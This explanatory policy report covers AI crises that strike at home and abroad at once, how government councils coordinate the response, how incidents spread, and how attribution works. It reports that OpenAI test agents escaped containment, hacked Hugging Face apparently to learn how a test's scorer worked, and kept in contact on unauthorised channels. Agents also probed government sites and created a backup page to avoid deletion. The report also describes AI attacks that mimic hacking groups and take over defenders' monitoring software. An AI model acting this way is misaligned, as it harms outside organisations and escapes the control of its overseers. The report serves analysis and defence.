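# AI crises that strike at home and abroad at once, and how governments coordinate the response

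## What an AI national security crisis is, and why governments separate home from abroad

An AI national security crisis is an incident involving artificial intelligence (AI) that is grave and urgent enough to need decisions from a country's top leaders. The largest have so far occurred only in planning exercises. A recurring claim is that an incident involving very advanced AI would probably unfold at home and overseas at the same time, and would pull in agencies well outside defence, diplomacy and intelligence, such as those responsible for hospitals, banks, electricity and disaster relief.

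Versions of this claim come mainly from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation that studies security policy. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Matan Chorev and Joel Predd point out that national security leaders rarely choose their crises. The attacks of September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned a president's plans, although policymakers could see many of the underlying forces beforehand. Chorev and Predd expect AI to cause crises that leaders don't choose either, this decade and perhaps within the current presidential term.

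In an interview with RAND, *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), Chorev says AI is "not just a national security capability" because it also affects jobs, manufacturing and democratic politics. He adds that governments do not control AI the way they controlled nuclear weapons. Jim Mitre, who held Chorev's post at RAND before him, gave a reason to expect trouble across borders in his March 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He described how an AI could break out of its developer's confinement and act across cyberspace on its own. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) says that neither Washington nor Beijing could manage rogue users, autonomous agents or cascading disruption alone.

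The full claim is an inference from these passages, none of which makes it alone. Chorev explains why planning is hard but does not list the agencies that would have to be involved on the first day, and Mitre's example is hypothetical. If the system runs on networks that cross borders, and civilian life depends on those networks, then a bad enough failure ought to appear in several countries and several ministries at once. That seems plausible, but calling it probable rests on judgement, not on a count of past cases. Chorev also warns against the habit of arguing that everything we know about the world disappears overnight.

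Some of the practical advice applies however likely the crisis is. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, recommended stronger links between the agencies that would respond to an AI incident, and a standing working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the National Security Council and the White House science office. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Mitre worries that the US government is not well prepared for the technology if it does arrive.

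### What counts as an AI crisis, and how one starts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions differ in ways that matter. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* requires only human-level or better cognition across "a wide variety of tasks". *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, an essay on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website, similarly describes human-level ability across a broad spectrum of cognitive skills. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), the political scientist Karl Mueller adds that such AI could do much of the work of improving itself with minimal human involvement, but says he and his co-author are not committed to any particular definition.

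A system that writes software better than any person but does little else well would fail the "nearly all" test, yet it could still do great damage through computer networks. The definition of AGI therefore matters less to crisis planners than to forecasters. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on a series of RAND crisis exercises, explicitly includes crises that "merely advanced AI" might cause. It argues for planning around crises because the effects of AGI could be so large, and are so uncertain in form, that the government will probably make policy mainly in response to particular incidents rather than in advance.

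Present AI systems are uneven in much this way. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a 2026 post by Fist, Khan and other researchers, including members of the Institute for Progress think tank, describes AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. According to the post, capabilities are doubling about every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. These claims are a summary by policy advocates, not test results. As for autonomy, in several incidents in 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) acted outside the limits their developers had set.

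An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or nearly does, through failure, misuse or theft. Most incidents never reach a head of government. If an AI tool recommends wrong doses at one hospital, the hospital can withdraw it and a health regulator can investigate. However simple or advanced the system, the same fault becomes a national security crisis when it forces leaders to make decisions too large for any one department, such as whether to shut down a service that hospitals across the country depend on or whether to accuse a foreign state of sabotage.

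Crises of this sort usually start in one of three ways. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot reliably stop it. An agent that strays beyond its task but halts when an engineer cuts off its access has caused an incident, perhaps a serious one, but its operators have not lost control. Mitre describes the extreme case, in which the system's pursuit of its objectives gives it an incentive to resist being turned off.

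People can also misuse AI without any such failure, by asking for something harmful that the system then provides. Mitre's example is a "malicious mentor", an AI that explains to non-experts each step towards a dangerous weapon such as virulent malware. He concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is a long way from building one, though he thinks other technologies are lowering that barrier too. Both criminals and states can misuse AI. Mitre also considers a cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot strike back.

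A crisis can also begin with the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model. The company that built it, known as a frontier developer if its models are among the most capable, cannot switch off the copy or see what the thief does with it. Leaders might face a crisis in which no one has yet suffered harm and the main facts are who has the copy and what they intend to do with it.

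One of these beginnings can lead to another or resemble it. A thief may strip out a stolen model's safeguards and sell access to people who misuse it. A system that has escaped its operators might copy its own weights to machines in other countries, which would look much like a theft to an investigator.

### Why governments keep home and abroad apart

Governments separated domestic from foreign affairs long before computers. Britain set up separate Home and Foreign Offices in 1782, and its domestic security service, MI5, and its foreign intelligence service, MI6, both grew out of a single bureau founded in 1909. Most democracies have a similar arrangement.

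Governments separate home from abroad for mostly good reasons. At home a government deals with people who have rights against it, so its officers generally need a warrant to search, and courts review what they do. Abroad it deals with other states through negotiation, spying or force, and much of that work is secret. A government that let its spies and soldiers treat its own citizens under the rules it applies to foreign armies would soon be a danger to them. Separate agencies grew up under the separate laws. In the United States, Congress also funds the armed forces and embassies through different bills from those for health or disaster relief, and different committees question the officials who spend the money. Federal systems divide the work further, since states or provinces run much of the policing, public health and emergency response that a domestic crisis would need.

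The National Security Act of 1947 shows both the division and an early attempt to bridge it. The act created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) but denied it police, subpoena and law-enforcement powers and any internal-security role, partly because members of Congress feared a secret police. It also created the National Security Council (NSC), a committee of senior officials under the president, to advise on the "integration of domestic, foreign, and military policies" that bear on national security. During the Cold War, however, the council dealt mostly with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons and wars in Asia, and its staff came largely from the diplomatic, military and intelligence services.

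The attacks of September 2001 showed the danger of separating foreign from domestic security. The plotters had trained abroad and struck from inside the country, and the commission that investigated the attacks found that they had fallen into a gap between the agencies watching for foreign threats and those watching for domestic ones. In October 2001, President George W. Bush responded by creating a Homeland Security Council alongside the National Security Council (NSC), with its own White House staff. Congress gave the new council a basis in law the following year, in the act that also created the Department of Homeland Security. The case for a separate council was that somebody had to work with governors, hospitals, airports and fire services, and an NSC staff occupied with Afghanistan and then Iraq was unlikely to give them much time. But two White House staffs now handled parts of the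 same threat, and the newer one had less influence.

President Barack Obama believed that homeland security and national security belonged together. He ordered a review early in 2009 and in May merged the White House staffs that handled them. But the Homeland Security Council still existed in law, and a president could still convene it. The agencies kept their own statutes and budgets, and Congress kept its separate committees. Since 2009, one group of White House officials has therefore been able to follow a crisis both at home and abroad, while the people with the power to act on it have remained responsible for only one or the other.

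Those people would meet in the Principals Committee, the NSC's cabinet-level forum, which took its modern form under President George H. W. Bush in 1989. The national security adviser normally chairs it without the president present, which lets members disagree before the president has to choose. They review what the government knows, weigh the options their staffs have prepared, and send the president a recommendation or a statement of where they differ. The committee has no operational powers. If it favours an emergency order to electricity companies, the energy secretary still has to find the legal authority to issue one.

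Each president sets the membership by memorandum, so the list changes. It normally includes the secretaries of state, defence, the treasury, energy and homeland security, the attorney general, the White House chief of staff, the director of national intelligence, the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The group therefore covers finance, energy and law enforcement, which is broader than the phrase "national security" suggests. The health, transport and agriculture secretaries usually attend only when the agenda calls for them. If an AI crisis first showed up in hospitals, the health secretary might know the most about the damage but not be at the meeting unless invited.

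### One cause, or a coincidence

Three different situations can put domestic and foreign trouble on the committee's table in the same week, and they call for different responses.

A domestic crisis may simply have foreign effects. Suppose an AI system that schedules cargo at American ports fails, and factories in Europe run short of parts. European governments will want to know how long the delay will last, but they have nothing to repair. Once the ports are working again, the shortage in Europe ends too.

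Two separate crises may also arrive together. RAND used such a pair in one of its day-after exercises, short games in which players act as senior officials after a crisis has begun. In the scenario that Girven describes, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have reached it already and asks Washington for immediate support. Both events belong to the same technological race, but a decision about the company would not settle what to do about China, and two teams could work on them at the same time. The main conflict between them is that both need attention from the same few leaders.

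A single cause can do harm both at home and abroad. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a game in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus leads to a global pandemic. In the scenario Smith and colleagues used, uncontrolled AI agents spread through the world's digital infrastructure and undermine economies and armed forces. The response to such a crisis does not divide neatly into domestic and foreign work. If American engineers cleared the agents from every network in the United States, copies running abroad could come back in. Evidence about the cause might be on a server in another country, and a measure that protected one government's networks could alarm another government.

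Some cases don't fit neatly into one of these descriptions. In Societal Warfare, a scenario from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, Americans are already angry about jobs lost to AI and about its safety. China exploits that anger with a propaganda campaign, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The domestic anger and the foreign campaign do more harm together than either would have done alone.

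The harder problem is that leaders have to act before they know which situation they are in. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes another RAND game, in which cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications while Taiwan suffered crippling disruption just before a major typhoon. The typhoon was a coincidence, but the attacks could have come from the Chinese state, from a Chinese AI system that its operators no longer controlled, or from someone else exploiting the confusion. The players never established which. An official who treated the American and Taiwanese attacks as separate events would assign them to separate teams, and each team might then have only half of the evidence linking the attacks.

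## How one AI incident spreads across borders

To judge whether trouble in two countries has one cause, an official needs some idea of how an AI incident could spread between them. An AI agent, or copies of it, could move through networks. An incident could appear in many countries at once because they all rely on the same model. Somebody could steal a model, or learn something dangerous from one, and use the model or the knowledge in another country. Or the incident could stay where it began while other governments react to it. Events in 2026 produced a good deal of evidence about agents moving through networks, a little about shared models, and almost none about stolen models or the reactions of rival governments.

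### Agents that move through networks

This kind of spread begins when an agent gets access to something outside the environment its operators intended. It can then spread over the ordinary internet, because cloud companies rent out computers in dozens of countries, businesses connect their systems to one another's, and people leave passwords and access keys exposed online. An agent that finds such a key can act on a machine abroad as easily as on one nearby. It can do this while still running on its developer's computers, in which case the developer can end the incident by stopping the run. If the agent has copied its weights to machines elsewhere, someone has to find each copy and persuade or compel the machine's owner to shut it down, possibly under another country's law.

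The developer has the best chance of preventing this. It can keep the agent off the internet, watch for odd behaviour and stop the run if it sees any. If those measures fail, stopping the agent depends on the defences of whoever it reaches. That happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers around the world.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of one group of servers. Along the way, they used an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies. Most of the activity came from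 a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. If they had, the damage could have reached anyone in any country who downloaded the altered files.

Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received test tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they seem to have attacked mainly to find clues about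 how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI tools to read the logs, though they describe these tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They did not check OpenAI's own report, but the main dates have some outside support. Dubach, drawing on Hugging Face's timeline, also says the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July.

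Hugging Face therefore noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff did not find evidence that their agents were involved until 20 July, while following up an alert about activity inside their own network. By then, twelve days had passed since the agents reached the internet, and a week since Hugging Face had shut them out.

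OpenAI had also seen earlier warning signs, and it concedes that some of them could have led it to respond sooner. In late May one of its teams saw agents getting onto the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to agents that were using internal software to communicate, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

### Government websites, a German wiki and other tests

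After the attack, OpenAI began searching its records for other cases. The search covers roughly 50 petabytes and may take months, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). By 26 September, the company had notified more than 100 organisations. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that four were Australian government bodies, including the agency that administers Medicare.

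On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US federal websites over the summer had also gone beyond their instructions. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, agents collected public information and then posted it elsewhere online. At the Department of Education they found keys that give software access to government data, though they gathered only public information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Transluce, a company that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

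In June, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without authorisation. In a separate incident that month, a model altered an organisation's internal system and took 147,451 rows of non-public data. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI, inclusiv o plată neautorizată* reports that OpenAI classed both incidents as critical. The company disclosed them in October, along with two less serious cases, and had discovered three of the four only in August or September.

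Other cases were closer to vandalism. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents used a German wiki as a message board and that OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks. When the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent responded by creating a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" (eSecurity Planet, *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*). Agents also left data on a high-school teacher's chemistry site and on the personal websites of Polish technology workers (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). This wider activity "did not amount to hacking", according to a Reuters report carried in The Express Tribune (*Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*, 2026).

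OpenAI's rival Anthropic had similar incidents. It disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that agents running on an OpenAI model had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services. The test required neither action, according to the *Oversight letter to OpenAI* from Rep. Casar's office. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, according to OpenAI, so the agents had not escaped from anything.

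Agents in these cases moved from one company to another, from the technology industry into government and health data, and from the United States into Germany, Poland and Australia, mostly before anyone responsible for them noticed. But no case forced a country's leaders to handle both an emergency at home and one abroad. OpenAI still considers the Hugging Face incident the most severe it has found, and the victim in that case cut off the agents within days.

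California takes a harsher view. In a November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, its attorney general counted the Hugging Face incident among 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the phrase means that operators cannot reliably stop a system, this incident is a borderline case. OpenAI stopped the tests soon after its staff started looking into them, but it did not report until 23 July that all work with that family of research models had been shut down. It then found another version still running, which it shut down on 29 July.

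Most of the incidents on OpenAI's public list took place in May or June and came to light months later. Although the affected organisations did not go through one emergency together, they heard the news at about the same time, because a single company's review had brought it to American and Australian agencies by late September. Worse findings could confront several governments in the same week, even if the harm had built up over half a year.

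### One model in many countries

When many countries use the same model, one event can affect every connected customer at once, without spreading from country to country. The event may be a fault in the model or the service that runs it, or a decision by the developer or a government to switch it off. A hospital or bank can protect itself by keeping a second supplier, an older version of the model or staff who still know how to do the work by hand. The second supplier has to use a different model, because a company that resells the first company's model will fail along with it.

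On 25 November 2026, ChatGPT began returning errors to users in several countries. IrtaFax's *Збій у ChatGPT 25 листопада* (2026) reports that complaints started at about 11:48 Coordinated Universal Time and that those from Ukraine peaked three minutes later. Users in Britain and Germany also reported many problems. The fault affected business subscriptions and programming tools, and OpenAI did not immediately publish a cause. The outage was presumably a nuisance for most users. Such a fault would become a crisis only if essential services depended on the same system and had no substitute.

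Some of the organisations that would respond to a crisis already share an AI supplier. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland among those with access to its cyber models. Ukraine's digital ministry uses an OpenAI tool to help defend civilian infrastructure. If a crisis began with a fault in those models, defenders in several countries could lose the same tool when they most wanted it. It is unclear how much harm this would do, because much of the work OpenAI describes is finding software flaws, which can often wait a few days.

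Hugging Face ran into a version of this problem in July. Its investigators wanted AI help with their logs, but the safeguards on other companies' models could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The investigators instead ran GLM 5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines to reconstruct about 17,600 events. A downloaded model keeps working when its developer restricts or closes its service, but nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

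An outage is also easier to deal with than a less visible fault, because users can see it. If an update made a widely used model give subtly wrong answers about drug interactions, doctors in several countries might act on them before anyone compared cases. Developers can limit that risk by releasing an update to a few customers first. An order to shut down the faulty model to protect one country's patients would also cut off users in other countries.

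### Stolen models and dangerous knowledge

This kind of crisis starts when someone steals a model's weights or gets a model to provide something harmful. A thief can send the weights abroad as fast as the file transfers, and knowledge of how to make a weapon or run an attack spreads even more easily. Good security can prevent the theft, but afterwards the developer can do little except warn people what the model can do. Misuse is easier to stop when the model still runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can close the user's account.

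The July attack and the other agent incidents did not involve stolen weights, so they offer little evidence of how such a theft would play out. An older dispute is a closer parallel. In January 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of training its own models on the answers of American ones. David Sacks, then the White House official for AI, said there was substantial evidence for this and compared it to theft, according to Mezha's *OpenAI звинуватила китайський DeepSeek у використанні американських моделей ШІ*. Training on a model's answers can give a new model some of the original's ability, even if the developer never obtains the weights.

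Foreign users may not need to steal anything to use an American AI product in a campaign to influence American politics. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that China-linked operators had used ChatGPT to turn Americans against new data centres, US tariffs and US technological dominance. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues*, a Chinese technology company had been working for provincial government clients.

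OpenAI also expects attackers to imitate what its agents did in July. It calls such attacks a credible near-term threat and predicts that they will be more sophisticated. OpenAI has defensive products to offer, but the reasoning behind its forecast does not depend on that commercial interest. Once people know that groups of agents can break into a well-defended company, some will try to build such groups themselves.

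Theft and misuse differ from a spreading agent in their timing. A thief chooses when to first use a stolen model for harm, which may be months after copying it. Harm is therefore unlikely to occur at home and abroad within the same few hours by accident, but a thief could arrange it.

### How other governments react

An incident can also cause trouble abroad without any technical link, through how another government interprets it. That government might decide that the affected country is too busy to respond to something else, such as a cyberattack or a military move the other government had already planned. It might also mistake the incident for an attack. A prompt explanation from a source it trusts could prevent that mistake, but would not discourage a government looking for an opportunity.

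Most of the evidence on this comes from exercises, such as the RAND game in which players could not rule out that someone was exploiting the confusion around Taiwan. The July attack gives some idea of how long the uncertainty might last. For a week after shutting the agents out, Hugging Face did not know whose they were. When it learned they were OpenAI's, its chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

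If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, investigators in Beijing might have traced the activity to an American company. If they had asked the company about it on 17 July, it could have truthfully denied all knowledge. The investigators would have had little reason to believe the denial, and several days to decide what to do. President Trump and President Xi agreed in September 2026 to share information about AI dangers. That agreement might shorten such a delay, but only if the company had found out what its agents were doing.

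### The case against

The simplest objection is that most AI incidents stay inside the organisation that caused them. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, the RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026) accepts that incidents so far have done fairly little damage, mostly to those responsible for them. Nobody has good figures on how many incidents stay contained. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, but a list of known cases cannot show how many others there were or how many stayed contained.

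OpenAI's experience suggests that containment is fragile. In early July, its agents compromised an internal service and overloaded it until it failed. Staff took the service offline, blocked the flaws they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The incident was still confined to one laboratory, but a day later agents were on the public internet. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. This is a judgement about what comes next, and the harm done in July was limited.

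Jackson argues that the harm from AI accidents may spread more easily beyond the firm or country that caused them. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one part affects the next before anyone has time to intervene. Small failures combine in ways the designers did not foresee, and safety devices cannot catch them all. Companies are now adding AI agents, which act quickly and sometimes unpredictably, to systems that already have both features. Jackson concludes that governments should expect "normal AI accidents".

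Jackson sketches four possible futures. In the mildest, most incidents affect a single firm and little or nothing spreads. In the second, agents acting independently put enough combined stress on infrastructure to cause cascading failures. In the third, contagion spreads across whole industries and countries. In the worst, countries suffer repeatedly from incidents that others have caused. Jackson attaches no probabilities to these futures, so they are not evidence that contagion is likely. But the July attack fits his mechanism. Agents in one company's test found exposed keys and flaws in connected systems, and the main victim was a company that had no part in the test.

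Slow harms are a better objection. If AI gradually puts people out of work, or makes them less willing to believe what they read, the damage may be enormous without any single day when leaders have to start acting. Such harms can make a later crisis worse, as when a foreign campaign exploits anger about data centres, but they do not cause one overnight. Some sudden failures will also stay within one country. A system built for one country's courts or welfare payments can fail badly without affecting neighbouring countries, unless they use the same underlying model.

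Others expect AI incidents to resemble ordinary cyber incidents, which governments already know how to handle. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a traditional security incident. The companies took the familiar steps of replacing stolen credentials, rebuilding machines and calling in a security firm. OpenAI's technical report says that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

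That may be right about how to repair the damage, but it is a weak argument against spread across borders, because ordinary cyber incidents already spread that way. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, released in Ukraine, reached shipping, drug and food companies in other countries within hours. AI changes the number of attackers and the amount of human effort needed. Hundreds of agents worked on Hugging Face in parallel without a person directing them, and each could use what the others had found. Few investigators would have guessed their motive, which matters when a government tries to infer who attacked it from the choice of target.

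### When home and abroad are likely to suffer together

Most AI incidents will probably not hit a country and its neighbours within the same few hours. The risk becomes serious when a system can act across networks faster than its operators notice. In July the agents took about three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's live systems, and OpenAI took twelve days to discover its part in the attack. That gap is long enough for an incident to reach several countries unnoticed. This incident stayed short of a crisis because the agents did limited harm and ran on computers OpenAI could control.

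When countries share an AI model, how much they depend on it matters more than how quickly they detect a failure. If a service used in many countries goes down, users in those countries will almost certainly lose it at the same time, as ChatGPT users did in November. Whether the outage becomes a national security crisis depends on how many hospitals, banks or power companies rely on the service for urgent work and have no substitute.

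Political reactions are most likely to add a foreign crisis to a domestic one when relations between the countries are already bad and nobody can quickly establish the cause. This could happen even after a minor technical failure. An AI agent that strayed into an allied government's public website would probably lead to an awkward phone call, but the same agent in a rival's military network could start a confrontation before its developer knew it was missing.

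## Finding out who or what caused the crisis

Attribution means establishing who or what caused an incident, and whether anyone intended it. It connects the domestic and foreign sides of a crisis, because much of the evidence is at home, in the records of the companies that were attacked or that built the AI, while the decision that most depends on attribution is how to deal with other countries. Engineers can restore power to a city before anyone knows who cut it off, but a president needs some idea of the cause to choose sensibly between confronting a foreign state and asking it for help.

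Suppose AI agents running on Chinese servers are disrupting American and Japanese power stations. If the Chinese government sent them, Washington will want to deter further attacks, perhaps by moving military forces. If they escaped from a Chinese laboratory, Washington needs Chinese engineers to help find and stop them, and moving forces would make that help much less likely. The attack could look the same to the power companies in either case.

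### The evidence, and who holds it

Investigators usually start with network traces, the records that computers keep of connections, logins and commands. The victim holds many of these records but rarely all of them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had used a code sandbox, an outside service for running programs, on the way in, so the company had to match its own logs with the sandbox's to reconstruct the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's account, which groups the agents' actions into about 6,280 clusters. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, and Hugging Face used an AI model to decipher most of them.

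Most of the actions had failed, according to Fortune (2026), so investigators had to find the few that mattered among thousands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days and helped the company separate real damage from decoy activity. That speed is encouraging for crisis planners, but a timeline of an attack doesn't identify the attacker.

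Investigators also compare an attacker's methods with those of known hacking groups. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could make this comparison less reliable. They gave an AI model the published profiles of five groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, and had it imitate them while attacking simulated networks defended by another AI. The attacker won all ten runs against a company network and none of the ten against a military one. In the ten successful attacks, 55 to 80 per cent of the techniques the AI used appeared in the profile of the group it was imitating.

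The security firm Alias Robotics led that work, and the experiment measured overlap with published profiles, not whether the attacks would fool an experienced analyst. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the AI also took over the defender's own monitoring software and used it to control other machines, which wasn't in any of the profiles. That behaviour could help investigators recognise an AI attacker, but not identify who sent it. Still, a government that accused Russia mainly because an attack resembled earlier Russian ones would have a weaker case than it would have had a few years ago.

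Investigators could find the source much faster with the developer's logs. When an agent uses a model through a company's online service, the company can record the model's inputs and outputs and which account was responsible. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim can see what the agent did but not which account was behind it, while the developer, which has the account records, can't easily pick out the harmful session from the others running at the time.

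In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held half of the evidence about an incident, and they connected it almost by accident. While investigating an attack on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident only when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

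Chocron and colleagues propose a way to link an agent to its developer's logs. An investigator puts a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it, such as an invented reference number on a web page. The agent passes the text to its model, which puts it in the developer's logs. The investigator then asks each developer to search for the text within a narrow period. A long string that the agent has already read would also work, as long as no other session contained it at the time.

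An operator who wants to hide can rewrite everything before the model sees it, so Chocron and colleagues also tested combinations of features that are harder to remove, such as a page's layout and style. With a hacking agent, their method found 96.4 per cent of the marked sessions and wrongly matched 3.6 per cent of the others. When the operator knew which features might be in use and altered them, the method found only 71.4 per cent. If a developer had 10,000 innocent sessions running during a crisis, a 3.6 per cent error rate would produce about 360 false matches. Investigators could work through a list of that length, but a government could not accuse anyone on the basis of a match alone.

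Identifying the model is only a weak clue to who used it, because thousands of customers may use the same one. Even the right account can mislead investigators, because its owner may be another victim. In October 2026, Symantec's researchers described an attack agent designed to run on other people's AI services through exposed connections or stolen keys. This spares its operators the cost and hides who they are, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*.

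When operators run a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer may have no log of what they did. In November 2026 Google described what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, which used a system called exploit_agent. Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that the system was connected to several models, including some hosted locally. Google found it because its operators had left a server exposed. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces even when they succeed. That makes an attack easier to notice, but not necessarily easier to link to a person.

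Evidence of intent is the hardest to get. Intelligence agencies look for it in intercepted communications, reports from human sources and the movements of armed forces. Other governments, sometimes including the one under suspicion, also have useful evidence. If the same AI agents were wrecking Chinese factories too, a deliberate Chinese attack would look less likely. But Washington might have to ask Beijing for proof of the damage when it had least reason to trust the answer.

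### Whose system it was, and whether anyone meant it

Investigators may trace an AI agent's attack to a system, a company and a country and still not know whether anyone intended it. In an ordinary hacking case, the hacker they find usually meant to break in.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a preprint on oversight of autonomous weapons, separates three findings: whose system carried out an operation, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Establishing one does not establish the others. The July agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI had deployed them to practise hacking, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Google phát hiện cuộc tấn công hoàn toàn tự động bằng AI*, Google described the operators in the exploit_agent case as Russian-speaking but had not blamed a particular group or country. Russian speakers live in many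 countries, and most of those who hack do not work for a government.

An uncontrolled AI agent has a laboratory that built it, training that shaped it and someone who put it to work, but no ideology or associates to investigate. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators can trace the agent's history early on, but that this becomes harder as the agent acquires its own computers. The argument is based on a review of earlier research and 14 expert interviews, and there was no confirmed case of an AI operating beyond human control to test it against. It still seems sound, because a copy of a model running on rented machines no longer leaves records with its developer, so an investigation that starts a week late may find less.

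Experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed suggested that great skill used for a trivial purpose is one useful sign of an AI acting on its own. The July attack, apparently an attempt to get clues about how a test was scored, fits this well. But a foreign intelligence service looking at the break-in from outside would have seen the skill long before it learned the purpose.

Learning why an AI behaved as it did requires much more access than a victim has. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models' actions were at odds with the goals of their assigned tasks. According to The Decoder, METR would want a thorough independent inquiry to include running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. An American president could hardly expect a Chinese laboratory to allow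 all that during a confrontation. More than two months after the attack, researchers were still linking more cyberattacks to OpenAI's agents (Deutscher, *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*, 2026).

A government that ordered an attack could falsely claim that its AI had escaped, but other countries can partly test the claim by watching what the government does next. The claim becomes more believable if the government shuts down the servers the agents are using and hands over logs that other countries can check against their own. A guilty government could do some of this for show, but it would have to give up the attack to do it. A refusal is weaker evidence, since an innocent government might also want to keep foreigners away from its best AI models.

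### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's day-after exercises offer some evidence of how officials might behave while the cause of a crisis is uncertain. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months from spring 2025, with different players each time.

Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as members of the Principals Committee, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Players represented the interests of their assigned posts but didn't have to imitate the people who held them. After an expert briefed them, they questioned the expert, discussed options, and recommended a course of action to the president.

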